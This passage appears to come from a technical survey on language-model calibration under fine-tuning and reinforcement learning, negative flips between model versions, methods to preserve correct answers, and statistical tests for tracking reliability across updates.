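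Tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) examined models that answer questions about images and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on some datasets and worsened it on fewer.

The training objective may explain part of the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two versions were trained with log loss and were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison covers only one family of models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that models trained to score answers often favour confident-sounding ones, whether or not they are right.

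### Why rewarding right answers encourages overconfidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model gives with it. Always giving a confidence of 100% therefore doesn't reduce the model's reward.

Rewarding correct answers also pushes up the probability of whichever answer is most often right. Suppose that on a group of similar-looking questions, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A calibrated model that samples A and B at those rates is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always chooses A is right 60% of the time. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1, whereas log loss is lowest at 0.6.

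Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a version of this for whole responses, showing that a model can maximise the reward by always writing the same correct response. Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong. In their experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems from 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of the model's calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though it became more accurate.

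### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as for any Brier score, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is largest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.6, a model that states its confidence honestly receives an average reward of 0.36, while one that claims certainty receives 0.20.

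The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum reward of zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Log loss would reward deliberately wrong answers even with the correctness term. An honest answer with p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

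Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, maths and common sense.

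| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

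Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but the trained model appears to claim 100% confidence in every answer. A model that does this has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the error rate here was exactly 0.37. The AUROC of 0.50 is also what constant confidence would produce. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis reached 0.09. Outside HotpotQA, RLCR's calibration error was still high, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

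Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy by at most about one point on the tasks it was trained for. Ma, Wen and colleagues report a larger loss. Their method rewards the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, and on five maths benchmarks it was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If a model's more confident responses are more often right, training it towards right responses also raises its confidence, but an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which describes the best possible outcome and not the steps towards it.

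### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's confidence before it starts reasoning estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, while its confidence in a finished answer estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to state both. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first confidence is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two.

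The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with RLCR and simplified versions of other methods under the same conditions. Each cell gives the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 30-billion-parameter model second, calculated from the confidence the model stated after its answer.

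| Method | Maths (training domain) | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA (trivia) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 / 0.137 | 0.419 / 0.248 | 0.276 / 0.298 | 0.720 / 0.887 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.789 / 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.546 / 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

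The maths figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. In the other three columns, which don't have this problem, ordinary reinforcement learning made every ECE worse, and CALIBER's ECE was well below RLCR's in most cases. CALIBER's accuracy on the maths problems was 0.9 and 1.6 points below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

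Swapping the two targets tests whether matching each confidence to its own target matters. On trivia, the swap raised the larger model's ECE from 0.111 to 0.256. On maths, it slightly improved the smaller model's ECE, to 0.024, so matching helps mainly on unfamiliar subjects.

After training, the larger model was still far too confident on SimpleQA. It answered about 5% of the questions correctly, but its ECE of 0.399 implies an average confidence of around 45%. On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model's average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its confidence scores did not get better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Their AUROC was 0.585, about the same as before training.

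Newer methods train different measures of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserves two tokens, uses their relative probability as the confidence, and fits that probability directly to whether answers are correct. This avoids the extra noise from rewarding a confidence that the model has sampled as text.

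### Answers presented as the model's own

Some overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured models' confidence in each of the four options for an MMLU question. They showed the model one option at a time, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's turn.

| How they measured confidence | Average rise in confidence when the answer is the assistant's | Average rise in ECE |
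|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The claim that presenting an answer as the user's improves calibration by up to 26% comes from the last figure, which is an absolute difference of 0.26 in ECE, averaged over six models. The individual differences ranged from 0.002 to 0.436. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with an ECE 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers in the assistant's turn.

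Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

The test may exaggerate the practical benefit. Three of the four options are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The researchers found smaller but consistent average differences in ECE, from 0.06 to 0.18, on maths problems, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. A company could use the effect without retraining by sending each answer back to the model in a user's message and asking how likely the answer is to be right. The models would probably still be too confident. Even with the options in the user's turn, the models' confidences in the four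 options summed to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how the researchers measured them.

Another way to avoid retraining is to let the better-calibrated base model judge the tuned model's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* tested this on five Qwen3 reasoning models. The base models' probabilities worked poorly compared with counting how often the reasoning model repeated its answer, perhaps because long chains of reasoning are unlike the text the base models were trained on.

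### Keeping early uncertainty during fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model with several passes over a small labelled dataset, which brings back the problem of the 2017 image networks. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that ECE reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

Their method saves the early model, chosen on held-out data, and uses it as an anchor:

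loss = log loss + α · KL(early prediction, current prediction) + β · KL(prototype prediction, current prediction)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The prototype prediction depends on how close an example's features in the early model are to the average features of each class.

The first extra term works like a softer label. Suppose a question has two options, and the early model gave the right one a probability of 0.7. Without the prototype term, the loss is smallest when the model being trained gives that option a probability of (1 + 0.7α)/(1 + α), which is 0.95 when α is 0.2. If the early model gave the right option 0.99, the best value is 0.998. Training can therefore still produce high confidence on easy questions while limiting it on questions where the early model was less confident.

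On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the method cut the ECE of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from 0.172 to 0.036, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.9%. Anchoring to a later, more accurate model gave an ECE of 0.097. The benefit partly carried over to a new subject. After fine-tuning on easier science questions, ECE on common-sense questions was 0.125 with the anchor and 0.254 without it.

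Xie and colleagues compared their method with many other training methods but left temperature scaling out of their main results. This omission matters because temperature scaling could use the same held-out labels that their method needs to choose the anchor.

### Distillation

The effect of distillation on a student model's confidence depends on what the student imitates. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. The first imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The second wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on them, which is called on-policy distillation. The third was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

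The confidence score measures how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. It isn't a probability of being right, so it can be used to assess ranking but not calibration. The table averages results over four sets of maths problems. The first column gives the AUROC for predicting, before any reasoning, whether the model would solve a problem. The other two give the accuracy of a majority vote among many attempts, using either all of them or only the most confident tenth.

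| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all attempts | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitated solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was higher on problems it would fail than on problems it would solve. Yet its confidence over a complete solution was the only one that clearly improved the vote. Software that sends problems to a larger model when early confidence is low would work moderately well with the on-policy version but do harm with the reinforcement-learning version. Two of the four sets contain only 30 problems each, so the averages are rough.

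Distillation can also improve calibration if the teacher is well calibrated. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, learning from a calibrated ensemble lowered the fine-tuned Llama's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.172 to 0.120. For an image classifier, the same approach helped on CIFAR-100 but slightly raised ECE on Tiny-ImageNet, from 0.055 to 0.060.

### Are newer releases better calibrated?

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was clearly better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale.

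Later results don't support that as a rule. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly, and the largest tuned Gemma was more confident than the smallest on MMLU-Pro. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration until evaluations measure it.

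Commercial reasoning models from 2025 were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models on the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, although reinforcement learning made calibration worse in most of the controlled experiments. The commercial models differ in many other ways, and their developers may have trained some of them to state realistic confidence. A new release can therefore be better or worse calibrated than the last one, depending on what its developer rewarded after pretraining.

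## Which answers get worse after an update, and can uncertainty point to them?

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Researchers report the rate of negative flips as a share of either all cases or the cases the old version got right. The two rates are close if the old version was accurate but can be far apart if it was not. In the earlier example, version A got 850 of 1,000 cases right and version B got 30 of those wrong, so the rates are 3% and 3.5%. If the old version got only 300 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 90 of those wrong, the rates are 9% and 30%.

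### Counting flips with and without labels

Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. With both rates as shares of all cases,

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

Accuracy can therefore change little even when many answers flip. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, further trained a model to decline unanswerable questions about images. On 5,626 answerable questions, the model lost 62 right answers and gained 41, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points.

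Every flip is also a disagreement between the two versions, and counting disagreements takes no labels. If the versions disagree on a share D of cases, positive and negative flips together can't exceed D, which gives

negative flips ≤ (D − change in accuracy) / 2

With only two possible answers, the share of negative flips equals the limit, because two wrong answers must be the same. With more than two, some disagreements are between different wrong answers, so negative flips are rarer than the limit. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which may disagree on 1% to 19% of cases. Negative flips then make up 0% to 9% of cases.

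A team can estimate the change in accuracy on a labelled sample and count disagreements between the old and new models on all its inputs. Even without an accuracy estimate, the number of disagreements is an upper limit on the number of negative flips.

### Why new errors matter more than their number

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows some wrong advice.

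In a game that tested the idea, online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI helper recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gained nothing if they had the answer computed instead. Accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average, so workers had to learn where the helper failed, for instance on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the helper's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better with the update than without it if the new version made no new errors, but worse if it made some.

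An update can raise accuracy and still lower a worker's earnings. A worker who accepts exactly the 80% of recommendations that the old version got right earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version is wrong on 15% of all objects, 10% inside that trusted group and 5% outside it. Its accuracy rises to 85%, but a worker who still accepts the same group now earns 0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16, or 1.2 cents per object.

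Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, which is one minus the negative flip rate among those cases. When they retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, AUROC rose every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Routine updates change a model less than this retraining did.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers, which is the share of all cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 78.3%, but differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce negative flips on about 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

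*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found the same with BERT, an early language model, on tasks from GLUE. Changing only the random seed caused negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of cases in four tasks, so a count of flips needs a significance test before it can be attributed to the update. Moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy at recognising duplicate questions by 0.35 points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of cases. For tasks whose output is a structure, such as a parsed sentence, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of the new version's errors were negative flips.

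### Do uncertain answers flip?

Yan and colleagues checked whether uncertainty, measured with an ensemble, could identify the flipped images. These images had relatively high uncertainty, but it didn't clearly separate them from other images.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports a broader test on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It covers five updates within model families: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. It treats Llama 2 to 3 separately as a boundary case, because accuracy rose by 29 points on average. The models always chose the most probable token, so the flips didn't come from random sampling. On MMLU-Pro, the new version in each of the five updates got 25% to 29% of the questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly, even for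 Gemma, where overall accuracy rose by 14 points.

The main comparison was between the new version's confidence and signals of how much the update had changed its behaviour. For multiple-choice questions, one such signal is the divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the options. For maths and code, Sheng and Lu had both versions score the answer that the new version wrote:

likelihood drift = average log probability per token (new version) − average log probability per token (old version)

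A large drift means that the old version would have been unlikely to write that answer.

The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five updates for separating negative flips from other cases. "Old right" means the test included only questions the old version had answered correctly. The change signal is divergence in the first two rows and likelihood drift in the others.

| Benchmark | Confidence, old right | Confidence, all questions | Change signal, old right | Change signal, all questions |
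|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.67–0.77 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.80–0.99 | 0.71–0.84 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.65 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.52–0.76 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.51–0.72 |

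The low values somewhat overstate how well the signals work. These AUROCs seem to use whichever direction of a signal fits the results better, so they can't fall below 0.5. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence has an AUROC of 0.61 this way, but only 0.42 when a simple classifier had to learn the direction from other problems.

Sheng and Lu also tested what each signal adds when combined with the new version's confidence. On MATH, likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates, and on MBPP it helped for four of the five. It added little on GSM8K. They suggest that confidence works best when the answer is a single choice, whereas a program can look fluent and still fail because of one line. Combining several change signals was rarely better than using the best one, but the best one varied with the task and the update.

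The old version's low confidence did not reliably predict which answers would flip. Its AUROC for ranking flips was 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. For the update from Llama 2 to 3, however, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so flips tended to be answers in which Llama 2 had been more confident.

### Why knowing the old version was right matters so much

On MMLU-Pro, the old versions answered only 28% to 42% of the questions correctly. The counts for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 show the effect. The second row is approximate because it is derived from the reported accuracy gain of 2.1 points.

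| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 365 |
| Old version wrong | 428 | 1,327 |

If the test includes only the questions the old version answered correctly (the top row), every error by the new version is a negative flip, and confidence is good at finding errors. Over all 3,000 questions, only 365 of the new version's 1,692 errors (22%) are negative flips. Low confidence can suggest that the new answer is wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether the old answer was right.

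If confidence separated the flips from all correct answers with an AUROC of 0.85, but from the other errors no better than chance (0.5), the overall AUROC would be (1,308 × 0.85 + 1,327 × 0.5)/2,635, or 0.67. The measured value was 0.63. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 was already right on 91% of the questions, removing the filter lowered the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.74.

Divergence scores are near-perfect in the top row because it includes only questions the old version answered correctly, so a negative flip there is any changed answer and can be found by comparing the two answers. Without that filter, divergence also picks up corrected errors and changes from one wrong answer to another, but it still did better than confidence on both multiple-choice benchmarks. A team that can run both versions can at least set aside every question on which they agree, since none of those can be a negative flip.

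### Sending doubtful cases back to the old version

Sheng and Lu then used the signals to pick the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk and answered those with the old version.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a change signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the change signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
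| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the last row shows a clear net gain, of 3 out of 164 programming problems, because five flips were repaired and two right answers were lost. Sheng and Lu also picked the change signals after seeing the results, so a team that picks them in advance can expect a smaller gain.

The method works poorly because a better version has more positive flips than negative ones. The Qwen update in the first row had 45 negative flips and about 166 positive ones. Sending questions back repaired 12 of the negative flips but undid about 16 of the positive ones. Computing a change signal also requires running both versions on every question.

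The code results are based on few cases, with 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval. The models are small, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The signals also require access to the models' probabilities or internal states.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) combines the versions' answers instead. Its method estimates each label's probability from how accurate each version was on labelled data, and replaces the old answer only if the new one is more probable by a chosen factor, such as 10. Suppose an 80% accurate version predicts "truck" and an 85% accurate one predicts "deer". If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other classes, "deer" is (0.85/0.15)/(0.80/0.20), or 1.4 times, as probable as "truck". This is below 10, so "truck"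 stays. With ten classes, a third version, also 85% accurate, that predicts "deer" raises the ratio to 72, and the answer changes. But versions trained on similar data often share mistakes, so the real ratio would be lower.

### Training the new version to keep right answers

Developers can also reduce flips during training. The usual method, distillation with the old version as teacher, adds a penalty for differing from the old version's outputs. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation makes the penalty six times as large on training cases that the old version got right. They tested it by training a ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet.

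| Method | Negative flips | Error rate of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks for both versions | 1.70% | 25.98% |

The drawback is clearer when the update is a real improvement. When ResNet-18 was replaced with the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but raised the new version's error rate from 25.85% to 26.53%. Positive flips must therefore have fallen from 9.28% to 6.63%, so focal distillation prevented more corrections than new errors. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that distilling from the old version is equivalent to training under a limit on disagreement with it. Such a limit restricts good changes as well as bad ones, which fits these results.

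Ensembles reduce flips without using the old version, because averaging removes much of the random variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles of five cut negative flips by 56% when both versions used the same BERT, compared with 31% for distillation. When the new version was a larger BERT, distillation cut them by 36% and ensembles by 21%.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averaged the weights of several new models into one and found that this reduced flips as well as an ensemble did, without the extra computation of running several networks. Another method, ELODI, trains a single network to imitate an ensemble. According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), ELODI is more efficient than an ensemble but slightly less effective.

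For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains a compatibility adapter, a small set of weights added to the new base model. It starts as a copy of the new version's ordinary adapter for a task. When the model with the compatibility adapter predicts a token of the training text correctly, training pulls its probabilities towards the new version's; otherwise, training pulls them towards the old version's. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. Only one model has to run in use, but developers need a compatibility adapter for every task.

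Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. Träuble and colleagues treat these changes as harmless.

Another reason adding classes causes flips is that the new classes compete with the old ones. This shrinks the margin, which is the lead of the right class's logit over the highest other logit. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, counter this by adding a constant k to the logits of new classes during training and removing it afterwards. If k is 2, an old class has to lead a new one by 3 during training to get the probability that a lead of 1 would normally give, so the network learns wider margins for old classes.

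If k is too large, the network gets worse at the new classes. Ricci and colleagues therefore also distil from the old version and from a separately trained new one, so they have to train two new networks to deploy one. With a ResNet-18, negative flips on the old classes fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.2% to about 6% on ImageNet. The better of their two variants also had a slightly lower overall error rate than ordinary training. They tested only image classifiers.

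### Adding abstention without losing right answers

Teaching a model to abstain is also an update, and it can make the model refuse questions it used to answer correctly. Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier that estimates from the first token's logits whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". Zhang chooses the highest threshold that keeps the loss of correct answers on held-out data within a chosen limit.

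The table compares ReFrain with two ways of training the model itself to abstain. Losses and corrections are among the 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses up to 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
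| Plain abstention training | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The threshold matters as much as the score. Applying the classifier's default threshold to the same score rejected 92% of the unanswerable questions but lost 298 right answers.

ReFrain can't correct errors, because it only replaces answers with abstentions. It also declines fewer unanswerable questions than plain abstention training. On a separate set with 912 answerable questions, ReFrain lost no right answers at either setting. Plain training lost 4, corrected 5 wrong answers and declined about 5 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. ReFrain's limit on losses isn't guaranteed to hold on new data, where the actual loss was 1.24% with a limit of 1%.

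ReFrain can also become less effective after an update. At the 0.5% limit, it declined 80.6% of unanswerable questions on the original model but 74.1% after fine-tuning, even though Zhang refitted both the classifier and the threshold.

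## How can reliability be tracked over many versions?

After every update, a team has to work out whether a difference in its measurements comes from the new version or from chance. This is easiest if the team tests every version on the same audit set, a fixed collection of labelled cases kept out of training.

### Telling a change from noise

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, version B got 60 cases right that version A had got wrong, and 30 wrong that A had got right. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 90 flips would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the actual imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

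z = (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) = 3.16

Chance alone produces a z beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time and beyond ±3.16 about 0.2% of the time, so B is very probably more accurate. The formula is an approximation that is accurate only with enough flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text and switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25 flips.

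Using the same cases for both versions makes the test much more sensitive. On two separate samples of 1,000 cases each, accuracies of 85% and 88% would give a z-score of only about 2.0.

The test works for any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an error went out without review. These errors rose from 30 under A to 56 under B. Even if the two sets of errors share no cases, z is 26/√86, or 2.8, and any overlap would make it larger. B is more accurate but lets more errors through without review, and neither difference looks like chance.

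ECE needs a different method, paired resampling, because it isn't an average over cases. The team draws 1,000 cases at random from its 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both versions' outputs for each case drawn. It computes the two ECEs and their difference, then repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling distorts this comparison because noise raises ECE. Version A's ECE was zero, but a typical resample of its cases gives about 0.014. Version B's gaps are much larger than the noise, so its ECE stays near 0.072. The resampled differences therefore centre on about 0.058, which understates how much calibration got worse.

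The Brier score is an average over cases and doesn't have this problem, but B scores better on it, at 0.101 against 0.110 for A, because B gets more answers right. Before an update, a team should therefore choose the measure it will use to decide whether to accept the new version.

### Models that answer differently each time

A language model that samples its tokens may get a question right today and wrong tomorrow without any update. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each version every question ten times and compared the shares of right answers. The comparison uses the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error:

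RCI = (new share right − old share right) / standard error of the difference

A value beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. When Qwen3 8B replaced Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Performance reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably worsened on 254. It worsened on more law questions than it improved on, while economics, physics and psychology gained. In the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, physics was the subject that lost.

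The Llama counts are less dependable. Most of the paper puts reliable changes at 21% of all questions, but its main classification implies 30%. The index is also too lenient for questions of medium difficulty, because it uses one standard error for every question. For Llama, a change of two right answers in ten counted as reliable. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two right answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. This matters less for Qwen, where the median reliable change was nine answers in ten. Cacioli reports that using separate standard errors by difficulty increased the number of reliable changes.

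Comparing a single answer from each version can miss reliable changes and can also show flips where there is no reliable change. When each version of Llama gave only its most probable answer, 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change (42%) showed no flip, and 83 of the 329 flips (25%) were on questions without a reliable change.

### Testing again and again

Suppose a team tests each of 20 updates at the 5% level, and none of them changes the model's reliability. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each update at 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3.0. The result with 60 and 30 flips narrowly meets that threshold.

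If the number of updates isn't known in advance, update t can get a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) of the 5%. The shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one, but the 20th update gets only 1/420.

Teams that test a running system after every new result can get many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

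An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose a model's error rate has been 10%, and the team wants to notice a rise to 20%. It starts with a score of 1, doubles it after every wrong answer and multiplies it by 8/9 after every right one. While the error rate stays at 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

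so the score doesn't grow on average. A non-negative number like this multiplier, whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed, is called an e-value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that the running product reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20. If the error rate rises to 20%, the product typically gets there after about 70 cases.

After a long quiet period, however, the product is close to zero and takes many cases to recover. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, therefore starts a new product at every step and adds them together, using the weights 1/(t(t + 1)). Farran's monitor applies this to calibration by recording where each outcome falls within the range the model predicted and checking whether the pattern changes. A model that is always equally overconfident triggers it only by chance. In simulations, the monitor detected changes about as reliably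 as the best standard detectors, but took much longer when only some inputs were affected. Delay is risky because cases from after the change gradually enter the comparison and weaken the signal.

Some monitors are designed to ignore changes in how often an outcome occurs. In a recession, more borrowers default, but a credit model may still identify the riskiest ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the loans that defaulted were the ones the model had rated as risky. A lender would need a separate check on the overall default rate.

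Reliability is also hard to track when labels arrive late. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes an alarm that needs no labels, for models that keep adapting after release. The alarm uses a cautious lower bound on the error rate, which limits false alarms but means it can miss real declines in performance.

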